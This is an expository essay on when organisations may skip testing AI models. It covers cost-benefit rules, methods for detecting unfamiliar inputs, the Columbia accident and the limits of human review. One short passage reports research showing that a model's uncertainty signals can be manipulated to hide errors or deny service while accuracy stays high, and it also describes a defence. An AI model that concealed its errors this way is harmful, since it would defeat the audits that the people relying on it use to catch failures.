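There is no formula for deciding when the cost of a safety measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. With a factor of 3, a duty holder should spend up to £3 to prevent £1 of expected harm.

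These factors can reverse a decision under the c/L rule. In the batch with 97 percent sound welds, each weld labelled "sound" carries an expected failure cost of about £60. An inspection costs £350, nearly six times as much, so a contractor applying a factor of 3 could refuse it. If each major failure also killed one person, the expected cost would be about £266. The inspection would still cost 1.3 times as much as the harm it prevents, but that is below the factor of 3, so the contractor would probably have to pay for it.

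The same reasoning applies to a test of the model. In the factory example, the value of information was £60,000. A perfect test would have a 10 percent chance of preventing £1 million of harm, an expected benefit of £100,000. At a factor of 3, the factory should accept costs of up to £300,000. The expected cost of inspectors if the classifier proved poor is about £40,000, which leaves £260,000 for the test. The factory may therefore be obliged to run a test that costs four times its value of information.

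The organisation could still refuse to have inspectors check every weld from the start, because that would cost £400,000, which is 3.7 times the £109,000 of expected harm it would avoid. At a factor of 10, it could not refuse, because 3.7 is below 10.

Di Francesco and colleagues use a less demanding standard. They treat a model's risk as ALARP once further verification costs more than its benefit, even if the cost isn't grossly disproportionate. Their calculation is a sound way to find tests whose benefit exceeds their cost, but it doesn't show that a duty holder may decline the other tests.

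UK law also limits the use of cost-benefit analysis. HSE does not accept it as an argument against relevant good practice unless the duty holder demonstrates "unequivocally" that the alternative is at least as effective. Where inspection by a qualified person is good practice for a type of weld, a contractor that wants to use a classifier instead has to show that the classifier is at least as effective. This would be hard to do without a test, however low the value of information.

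### When other people bear the risk

The organisation that pays for a test is often not the one that an error would harm. In Lijo's model, whoever finds a missed error bears the consequences, and this is often not the worker who skipped the check. As the AI improves, the worker spends less time checking, but the number of errors that reach other people stays the same until the AI is good enough for checking to stop altogether. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) likewise gives the worker and the institution separate stakes in the decision.

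Suppose a contract limits a welding firm's liability to £20,000 per failure, while each failure does £97,500 of damage. If the firm applies the c/L rule to its own losses alone, it will skip inspections at error rates up to 1.75 percent, nearly five times the rate at which an inspection becomes worthwhile once all losses are counted. The argument that checking Lavender's targets wasn't worth an analyst's time has the same flaw of leaving out other people's losses.

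HSE counts reduced risk to workers, the public and the wider community as a benefit of a measure, but it counts only the costs that fall on the duty holder. It ignores whether the duty holder can afford the measure, so a small firm can't justify a greater risk by pointing to its budget.

This answers the objection to the calculation itself, but the organisation usually does the calculation. It chooses the failure cost and the prior, and it gains by setting both low. HSE tells its inspectors to look for underestimated benefits, but not every country has such a rule, and a regulator will see only some of the decisions. When others bear most of the risk, someone who doesn't profit from skipping the test should at least review the inputs.

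### Rare catastrophes

Expected costs are least reliable for disasters. HSE gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE values this harm at about £37 million. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year, so the expected harm over the plant's 25-year life is only £9,283. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, which requires the owner to spend up to ten times the expected harm, the owner would not have to spend more than about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

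That answer depends on a probability that nobody can confirm by watching the plant. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 per year, the owner should be willing to spend ten times as much. HSE acknowledges that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely but severe events. An expected-cost calculation also treats one accident that kills ten people as equal to ten accidents that kill one person each. HSE says society is more averse to the single large accident and that decisions should reflect this.

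Defenders of the method can reply that the owner still has to decide how much to spend without a calculation, and that a calculation at least exposes the assumptions. HSE expects duty holders to vary the uncertain inputs and see whether the conclusion changes. If an input could be wrong by a factor of 3, a cost that is above the limit but less than three times it is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure.

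The owner can also use the price of a test to calculate how likely it must be to prevent the explosion to be worth buying. Suppose a model is used to warn the plant's operators of dangerous pressure, and an independent test of it costs £50,000. At a disproportion factor of 10, the test is worth buying if it has more than about a 1 in 7,400 chance of preventing the explosion over the plant's life. The owner doesn't have to estimate that chance exactly, but needs good evidence that it is below this threshold to refuse the test, and a few hundred successful warnings would not be enough.

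Working backwards doesn't remove the uncertainty. HSE also does not let a duty holder use cost-benefit analysis alone to show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, or use it at all to justify an intolerable risk. An owner who wants to skip the test would need other grounds as well, such as a relief valve that works even if the model gives no warning.

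## Can an organisation tell when a model is working outside its tested conditions?

A failure rate measured in testing applies only while new cases resemble the tested ones. If a contractor could recognise every unfamiliar weld, it could send those to an inspector and let the classifier handle the rest. Several methods can detect some unfamiliar cases, but none detects them all. The model's outputs are usually a poor guide to whether a case is unfamiliar, because they tend to look normal even when wrong.

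### What models do beyond their data

A regression tree, a common type of model for numerical data, sorts its training cases into groups and predicts one value for each group. Any case beyond the edge of the training data falls into the outermost group. If the largest ship in the training data was 200,000 tonnes, the tree predicts the same fuel use for an otherwise identical ship of 400,000 tonnes. Many popular models combine hundreds of trees, but they have the same limitation because every tree returns the value for its outermost group.

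Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026), in *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, measured the resulting errors using the fuel consumption that ships report to the European Union. They trained models on data from 2019 and 2020, and every model predicted the 2021 total to within a few percent of the reported figure. But the standard engineering calculation was 6.5 percent too high for dry bulk ships, which carry loose cargo such as grain, and 13.9 percent too high for container ships.

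The researchers then left the largest quarter of the ships out of the training data, and in a separate run they left out the smallest quarter. Tree-based models tended to predict too little fuel for the largest ships and too much for the smallest, as we would expect if they return the value at the edge of the training data. They also made large errors when the team trained them on one type of ship and tested them on the other.

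The pure machine-learning models also wrongly predicted that slowing a ship down would save almost no fuel, a fault that their good predictions for 2021 did not reveal. Engine power rises with the cube of a ship's speed, so a ship that slows by 10 percent needs about 27 percent less power. It takes 11 percent longer to cover the same distance, so its main engine should burn about 19 percent less fuel overall. A regulator who relied on the models would conclude that slowing ships down costs more than it saves, the opposite of what the engineering calculation shows. Extrapolation explains only a modest part of this fault, and Kasahara and colleagues could not fully explain the rest. A model can evidently be badly wrong about the effect of a change even when it is working close to its training data.

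Unlike trees, neural networks tend to continue in a straight line beyond their data, which may not match what happens in the real world. Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, tested two networks on a problem with an exact answer, the spread of heat along a rod. Both were accurate over the period in the training data. Their errors grew substantially when they predicted earlier times, when the temperature changes fastest, even though the team had trained one of them to respect the heat equation. Later times are easier to predict because heat evens out and small errors fade. A user could not have learned from the networks' accuracy on familiar data that predicting earlier times was riskier than predicting later ones.

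Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, call this problem silent extrapolation. They attribute it to the smooth functions that neural networks tend to learn. An input just outside the familiar region gets an output similar to those for nearby inputs, with no sudden jump that a user might notice.

### Storms and heat beyond the training data

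Sun and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation directly. They trained the weather model FourCastNet without any tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the scale, then had it forecast Category 5 storms. According to Tsakonas and colleagues, the model predicted mild conditions as a catastrophe approached. Anyone using that forecast to decide whether to evacuate could wrongly conclude that it was safe to stay. An ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed this failure, because Category 5 storms are so rare that they hardly affect an average over all weather.

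A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues compared forecasts of record-breaking weather around the world and found that physics-based models did better than AI models. According to *Beyond the record* (2026), which disputes the conclusion, Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that AI weather models are structurally limited in their ability to extrapolate. The concerns came from deterministic forecasts, which give a single figure. *Beyond the record* argues that a fairer test is whether a forecast assigns a meaningful probability to a new record, even if the average forecast stays within the historical range. For example, a forecast that averages 38°C but gives a 15 percent chance of breaking the 41°C record is a useful warning.

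Newer AI models, which give probabilities, have done much better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) finds that they missed far fewer heat records than the leading physics-based system. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined three such models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational form outperformed the physics-based system by a larger margin near cyclones than globally.

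These results don't contradict the FourCastNet experiment, because Sun and colleagues had removed every strong storm from the training data. The newer models learned from the full historical record, in which a temperature that breaks one town's record may be ordinary in another. The heat study does not rule out limits to extrapolation. It also leaves open whether AI models can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record, since such events are too rare for firm statistics.

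A storm can also be unfamiliar in ways other than its strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the rare storms that turned suddenly. Checking only whether a storm's wind speed was within the usual range would not have warned a forecaster of these poorer predictions.

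### Range and distance checks

The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar case is to record the lowest and highest value of each input in the test data and flag anything outside that range. This check takes almost no effort, but the developer has to disclose the ranges, and the check misses unusual combinations of inputs. For example, if testers X-rayed thin plates only at low voltage and thick plates only at high voltage, a thin plate X-rayed at high voltage would pass both range checks, although nobody has tested the classifier on such an image.

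A distance check can catch this. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the list of measurements for the new case, μ is the list of averages in the reference data, and Σ is a table showing how much each measurement varies and how closely the measurements move together. Suppose thickness and voltage have a correlation of 0.9. A weld that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a D² of about 2.4. A weld that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on thickness and 1.5 below on voltage has a D² of 45. If both measurements follow a bell curve, 95 percent of ordinary welds have a D² below 6, so the check passes the first weld and flags the second.

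Kasahara and colleagues applied this check to the inputs of their pure machine-learning models. They set the threshold so that 5 percent of the training cases would exceed it.

| Cases | Share beyond the threshold |
|---|---|
| Smallest quarter of dry bulk ships, left out of training | 32% |
| Largest quarter of dry bulk ships, left out of training | 45% |
| Dry bulk ships, with training on container ships | 90% |
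| Container ships, with training on dry bulk ships | 100% |
| Dry bulk ships with speeds cut by 20% | 10% |
| Dry bulk ships with speeds raised by 10% | 5% |

The check easily detected a different type of ship. It barely registered the changes in speed, although the models' predictions about speed were the ones that could reverse a policy. Across the tests, the distances it measured had little relation to the tree models' errors. Kasahara and colleagues therefore take a large distance to show that a case is unfamiliar, but don't take a small one to show that it is safe.

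The result also depends on which inputs the check covers. For a model based on the engineering equation, which uses fewer inputs, only 2 percent of the largest ships were beyond the threshold. So an organisation should measure distance on the inputs its own model uses. This is harder with images, because the distance between two images' raw pixel values is a poor measure of how similar they are. Engineers usually measure distance between the network's internal representations of the images instead, which a buyer can't do if the vendor keeps the network secret.

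### Density estimates and disagreement between models

A density estimate is a second model that learns how common each kind of input is, so that the organisation can flag the rare ones. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it can handle data that form several separate clusters, such as welds from two factories. But it needs a lot of data, and Tsakonas and colleagues describe a "likelihood paradox" in which such models often assign a high likelihood to simple but invalid inputs. A nearly blank X-ray, from a machine that failed to expose the film, might therefore pass as typical.

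Developers can instead train a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs, but they rarely have a representative set. Tsakonas and colleagues propose creating examples by altering valid inputs slightly until they are no longer valid. Their method applies to models that turn random noise into a prediction by moving it along a path, which is normally almost straight for any input. They train the model to take a crooked path for the altered inputs, so that a crooked path signals an unfamiliar input. They report near-perfect detection on artificial data, images and temperature forecasts, with almost no extra computation. These are the inventors' own results, and a buyer would still need to know whether the method detects inputs that are unfamiliar in ways that differ from the altered examples.

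Another approach is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points. They should agree on familiar cases, where the data constrain their answers, but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, so the organisation can flag any case on which they disagree. Training several large models takes a lot of computing power, so *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) instead compares the answers of copies of a single model saved at different stages of its training.

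Disagreement between models is a useful warning sign, but models trained on the same data may fail together, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a prediction is reliable. Ensembles of trees are particularly prone to this problem. Far beyond the training data, each tree returns roughly the value it learned at the edge of that data, so the trees may give nearly the same wrong answer.

### Letting the model abstain

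In selective prediction, a model gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Chow's reject rule is an early version. If a weld classifier abstains on the 200 images it is least certain about out of 1,000, an inspector examines those, and the classifier's error rate on the other 800 should be lower than its rate on the full set.

Having a model abstain when its confidence is low works only if it is less confident when it is wrong. Calibration, the usual measure of whether confidence is trustworthy, doesn't guarantee that. A classifier that states 94 percent confidence for every weld, and labels 94 percent of them correctly, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which welds to inspect. Rabanser shows that better calibration alone can't fix errors in how a model ranks its predictions by confidence, so a buyer should ask how the error rate falls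 as the model abstains more often, as well as whether its confidence is calibrated.

Like any other test result, the confidence threshold is known to work only under the conditions in which it was tested. If the developer chose it using carbon-steel welds, nobody knows how many wrong answers will exceed it on stainless-steel welds. The model can also have high confidence on an unfamiliar input and answer when it should abstain.

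Rabanser also shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty signals to hide errors, or to refuse service to certain people, while its overall accuracy stays high. His defence combines an audit of the model's calibration with a cryptographic proof that the audited model is the one producing the outputs. Although most buyers of a weld classifier have little reason to fear sabotage, a vendor has a commercial interest in a model that seldom abstains. An independent test should therefore cover the confidence figures as well as the labels.

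### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee about how often a model's stated range contains the true value. Suppose a model estimates the depth of cracks in welds. The contractor takes 99 welds that the developer did not use in training, measures each crack, and ranks the model's errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 0.5 mm, the contractor reports every new estimate as plus or minus 0.5 mm.

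The guarantee depends on the new weld being exchangeable with the 99 old ones, which means that every order in which the 100 could have arrived is equally likely. The new weld's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the errors are ranked by size. It has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, and if it is, it can't exceed 0.5 mm. The range therefore has a 90 percent chance of containing the true depth.

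To keep the share of ranges that miss the true value to at most α, the contractor sorts the errors from n old cases from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works or how its errors are distributed. It holds even for a bad model, though the ranges may be too wide to be useful.

Now suppose the contractor starts work on stainless steel, where half the model's errors are larger than 0.5 mm. The error on a new weld will tend to rank near the top, instead of being equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The contractor still reports plus or minus 0.5 mm with 90 percent confidence, but the range contains the true depth only half the time. Conformal prediction does not detect this change, so someone has to rule it out by other means.

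The guarantee can also mislead when the old and new cases are exchangeable, because it is an average.

| | Share of welds | Share of ranges that contain the true depth |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 95% | 92% |
| Stainless steel | 5% | 52% |
| All welds | 100% | 90% |

Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited*, raise both problems for models that guide the underground storage of carbon dioxide. They want operators to validate a model for the specific decision it supports and to keep checking whether conditions still match its evidence. For example, if ranges meant to contain 90 percent of measured pressures contain only 60 percent, the operator should recalibrate the model and reconsider whether the pressure could exceed its limit. A contractor could check a model's weld estimates in the same way by cutting open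 a few welds each month, but it would discover the problem only after relying on some bad estimates.

Average coverage, like a single accuracy figure, can hide false clearances because few welds are cracked. The contractor can avoid this by calibrating only on cracked welds. A 99 percent guarantee would require at least 99 cracked welds, and few contractors have that many.

### What no detector can guarantee

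A detector can learn only from the cases its developer has. Suppose stainless steel causes a weld classifier to make errors but paint doesn't. If the data include neither, they can't show which matters. A detector that flags everything new will raise needless alarms about paint, and one that tolerates some novelty may fail to flag the stainless welds.

Sometimes detection is impossible even in principle. If a crack in a new alloy produces exactly the same X-ray image as a harmless mark in the old one, no detector that sees only the image can distinguish them. A detector can therefore learn to identify unfamiliar cases reliably only if certain assumptions about them hold, such as that they don't overlap with the familiar ones. A developer who claims that a detector works should be able to state those assumptions.

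In the preprint *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue that no check based only on a model's predictions can certify that it is trustworthy. In their proof, two models are identical except that one ignores a particular input and the other gives it a large weight. That input is zero in every test case, so the two models give the same answers and get the same scores for accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage. In use, the input is sometimes 1, and the second model makes errors. A monitor that uses only the test predictions can do no better than chance at telling the two apart.

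For example, a weld classifier might learn to label an image "sound" whenever a certain manufacturer's mark appears in the corner. Test scores will not reveal the problem if none of the test images has the mark.

The proof is correct but narrower than the headline claim. It shows that such a pair of models can exist, not that deployed models often have this fault. It also covers only what a tester can learn before the model meets new conditions, so it doesn't apply to a monitor that examines inputs during use. Such a monitor could be very simple. If the hidden input is a recorded number that was always zero in testing, a range check will flag the first 1. The manufacturer's mark is harder to catch because each of its pixels has an ordinary brightness. The paper extends the result to inputs that are almost always inactive. In its simulation, conformal coverage for the two models differed by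 less than 0.005, while a measure of how they reached their answers differed by about 0.4.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that testers need access to the model's internal workings. Where a vendor sells only the outputs, they suggest that the vendor's auditors or a third party examine the model under a confidentiality agreement. Access would help with a fault that shows up clearly inside the model. But the researchers describe existing methods for explaining a model's decisions as fragile, so an auditor with access could still miss the fault. Buyers may find it more practical to collect test cases from as many real conditions as possible, since testers will miss the hidden input only if it never varies in the test.

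They also built a monitor that uses only the inputs a model receives, not the correct answers. On a collection of texts about climate change, its warnings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the model's errors up to six years later. When the monitor's warnings determined when the model abstained, errors fell by 28 percent. This is encouraging for gradual change, but most of the errors remained.

### Columbia and the Crater model

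Even when people know that a model is outside its tested conditions, they may draw the wrong conclusion from its output. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the crew were in orbit, engineers had to judge whether the shuttle could survive re-entry. They used Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a shuttle's heat-shielding tiles.

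Engineers derived Crater, which did not use machine learning, from a 1966 equation for the impact of tiny meteoroids, and checked it against tests with small pieces of foam and ice. In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) compared Crater's limits with the foam that hit Columbia's wing.

| | Limits of Crater's validation | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
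| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam's proportions, density and speed were all within the limits, but its volume was 400 times the largest anyone had tested. A range check on size would have flagged it. The engineer who ran Crater had reservations about using it for this foam. He had used the program only twice before, and he did not consult the more experienced engineers who had handled such analyses.

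Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to extreme heat. The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. They considered Crater conservative because it had overestimated the depth of damage in tests with small projectiles. The formula also did not account for the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the outer part.

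Both points were true, but neither showed what a block of foam that size would do. Crater's tendency to overpredict was a test result, so it had been shown only for the tested conditions. Outside those conditions, according to CAIB, the formula's precision is unknown. The engineers recognised that the foam was unusual, but they assumed that Crater would still overpredict.

Accepting Crater's prediction at face value would also have been wrong, because the fatal damage was to the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon, not tile. For that part the engineers used a similar formula based on tests with ice, which indicated that an impact at more than 15 degrees would break through. In one of their scenarios the foam hit at 21 degrees, but they judged that it would not penetrate because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but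 nobody analysed the leading edge further.

The two alarming results gave the engineers good reason to look for a hole in the wing, though they did not prove there was one. According to the board's account, which Spaceflight Now reprinted, NASA staff made three requests for images of the shuttle in orbit, and managers declined to obtain them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, said there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. If that were true, the images would have had no value for decisions about the flight. But at the same meeting another manager said that engineers were still discussing what they could do if they found damage.

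Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. In July, investigators ran the kind of impact test that had been missing, and it punched a hole that supported the board's explanation of the accident, according to Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003).

As with Crater, NASA relied on extrapolation when it certified the shuttle's bolt catchers, which catch pieces of the bolts that release the booster rockets. According to the board's findings, also published by Spaceflight Now, NASA based the certification on an analysis of similar but not identical parts and did not test the ones that flew.

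### What to do with a flagged case

The most direct response is to test the model on more cases of the same kind. If a check flags thick stainless welds, the contractor can collect some, establish which have cracks, and test the classifier on them. It can also extend the tested conditions gradually. Yadav and colleagues predicted temperatures just beyond the training data, compared the predictions with the exact answer, corrected the method and moved a little further out. A contractor could start with slightly thicker welds. Crater's testers left out larger debris because they did not believe it could hit the shuttle. An organisation should not let its assumptions about what can happen decide what it tests.

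If there is no time for a test, the organisation needs a fallback. Menke and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who may override the model and what happens when it abstains, such as switching to a trusted simulator or to cautious default limits. Without such a rule, an alarm may have no effect. In the fatal 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving car's software kept changing its classification of a person walking a bicycle. This was a clear sign of uncertainty, but as Tsakonas and colleagues recount, the car continued on its course instead of making an emergency stop.

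The fallback also has to be better than the model on the flagged cases. For example, the newer AI models missed far fewer heat records than the physics-based system, which a forecaster might assume is the safer choice for record heat. An organisation should therefore compare the model and the fallback on past cases that the check would have flagged.

Narrowing the use is often cheaper than either. The contractor can restrict the classifier to carbon steel and send all other welds to an inspector. The cost depends on how many welds the check flags. If 5 percent of ordinary welds exceed the threshold, the check would flag about 50 in every 1,000 even if nothing had changed, and inspecting those at £350 each would cost £17,500. A higher threshold would save money but miss more unfamiliar welds, and the c/L rule can help to set it. Some regulators allow reliance on a prediction only if the model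 has a stated applicability domain.

Where the physics is well understood, the organisation can build it into the model. Kasahara and colleagues combined an engineering equation with a machine-learning correction that was not given the ship's speed or anything derived from it. The correction could adjust the overall level of predicted fuel use, but only the equation determined how fuel use changed with speed. They got better results from a simpler model, which multiplied the equation's output by a single factor fitted to the data. It was nearly unbiased in the 2021 test and kept the expected response to speed.

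This option isn't available for every decision. For example, no equation predicts who will develop sepsis. An engineering formula also still needs to be tested under the conditions where it is used, as Crater showed. Menke and colleagues point out that a model can obey the laws of physics and still give unreliable forecasts when conditions change.

For some decisions, nobody can run the relevant test in time. A carbon dioxide store has to hold for centuries, so its operator can't wait to see whether a forecast was right. Menke and colleagues suggest asking whether a proposed action would be acceptable under every plausible forecast. If an injection rate is safe only when the model is right, the operator can choose a lower one.

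## Can a human reviewer take the place of a test?

No method for spotting unfamiliar cases catches all of them, so many organisations also have a person approve every output. This gives them quite a reasonable argument for skipping the test. If a competent inspector checks every weld image that a classifier labels "sound" and rejects every wrong label, the classifier's mistakes never affect the pipeline, and its exact error rate matters much less.

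### Multiplying two error rates

The argument can be written as a formula:

r = e × m.

Here e is the chance that the model gives a dangerously wrong output, m is the chance that the reviewer approves an output when it is wrong, and r is the error rate after review.

Suppose a classifier wrongly clears 1 weld in 100, and an inspector working alone misses 10 percent of cracks. Multiplying these rates gives 1 in 1,000, which could understate how many cracked welds pass both checks, because the 10 percent applies to cracked welds in general rather than to those the classifier wrongly cleared. Many of the cracks the classifier misses are faint and hard for anyone to see, so the inspector might miss 30 percent of them. If she sees the label "sound" before the image, she might search less carefully and miss 60 percent.

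| Miss rate used in the formula | m | Defective welds passed per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector's usual rate | 10% | 100 |
| Her rate on the classifier's mistakes, without seeing its label | 30% | 300 |
| Her rate on the classifier's mistakes, after seeing its label | 60% | 600 |

Only the last increase is automation bias. The first would occur even if the inspector never saw the classifier's answer.

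### Doctors shown wrong advice

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations given to half the physicians. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, this group gave the right diagnosis in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the group with error-free advice.

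If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, physicians got about 62 percent of those right. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so those who read the wrong advice may have done worse. However, the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so the trial can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the effect of not having good advice.

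In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. For each question, they recorded their own answer, looked at CORA's answer and citations, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, a large improvement over working alone.

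For an organisation that wants people to catch a model's errors, the more relevant comparison is with CORA alone. The published counts imply this split:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

The physicians reached the right answer in only 34 percent of the cases that CORA got wrong. They also gave wrong answers in 67 cases that CORA got right, a type of error that the simple formula leaves out. Accepting every answer from CORA would have led to 92 errors instead of 128. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and a doctor who can examine the patient has more information.

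Explanations do not reliably stop reviewers from being misled by wrong recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions from language models, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Warnings look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians evaluated six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, half of them wrong. Those who also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. But the ratings came from three other language models, so an organisation that relied on them would need to test those models too.

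### When people and models do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone, as two tasks from one set of experiments show.

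| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, review works best when the reviewer is more accurate than the model. An organisation that hasn't tested the model doesn't know whether its reviewers are more accurate than it.

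The experiments predate today's stronger models, so they may understate how many tasks models now do better than people. The experiments also mostly measured overall performance. A reviewer could lower a classifier's average accuracy by rejecting sound welds and still make the pipeline safer by catching some cracked ones that the classifier missed.

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave gave participants short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others.

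The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0 percent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. A wrong chatbot therefore raised the miss rate in the formula from 54 to 69 percent, even though participants consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they did consult it, they followed its wrong answers 80 percent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

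The 80 percent figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because people who couldn't solve a puzzle may have been more likely to ask for help. The comparison between 45.8 and 31.5 percent doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned access to the chatbot at random. But the participants weren't experts, and nobody had told them their job was to catch errors.

### Therac-25

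The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, ran on conventional software. Its safety case relied partly on an operator who had to confirm its actions. Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, describes what went wrong in an opinion piece for Military Times.

The machine often stopped with an obscure error message, and the operator could press P to proceed. Most of the messages were unimportant, so operators got used to restarting the machine, by Dickerson's account dozens or even hundreds of times a day. When the software malfunctioned, they pressed P as usual. One operator restarted the machine several times without knowing that each restart gave the patient another overdose. The machine overdosed patients in six accidents, three of them fatal.

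Even a careful person could fall into this habit. Suppose an operator sees 40 messages a day for 200 days, and one of the 8,000 signals an overdose. Pressing P is the right response to the other 7,999. The messages did not help the operator recognise the exception, so asking for more care would have achieved little. A separate measurement of the dose, available before the operator pressed P, could have helped much more.

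### The BlueCruise crashes

Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes in which Mustang Mach-E cars using the system hit stationary vehicles at night. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no record of braking or steering by the driver or the system before either impact.

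In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a stopped Honda and killed its driver. The infotainment screen had distracted the Ford's driver, who relied too much on the automation. In Philadelphia the following month, a Mach-E travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone killed two people. The NTSB attributed that crash to the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a mobile phone. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the system.

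In both cases, the car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stopped vehicle, so an attentive driver had some chance of avoiding it. The NTSB found that these conditions were probably beyond the capabilities of the Fords' collision avoidance systems, which left the driver as the main safeguard.

Ford had installed a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, but a brief glance ahead reset its alert timer. The camera also couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that a Ford spokesperson told CNN the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures". That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which concerned Ford's design of the system rather than broken parts.

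We can't learn from two crashes how often drivers fail to intervene, or how many crashes BlueCruise prevents. The San Antonio crash is better evidence about ordinary inattention, because the Philadelphia driver would have been dangerous in any car.

### The conditions for useful review

Review is more likely to work if the reviewer has information that the model lacks. An inspector who sees only the X-ray image that the classifier used will tend to miss the same faint cracks as the classifier, but an ultrasonic scan could reveal them. At Purolea, the extra information would have been knowledge of the drug rules. None of the experiments above varied how much extra information the reviewer had, so the evidence that it helps is mostly indirect.

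A human reviewer is a poor substitute for a test when the model selects the information they review. When physicians in the CORA study had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The difference is large, though it comes from only 48 cases.

The reviewer should also judge the case before seeing the output, but this helps only if the reviewer still considers that judgment afterwards. All the physicians in the CORA study recorded their own answer first, yet they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 17 of those 48 cases. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but working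 with the AI did not prove better than using the AI alone.

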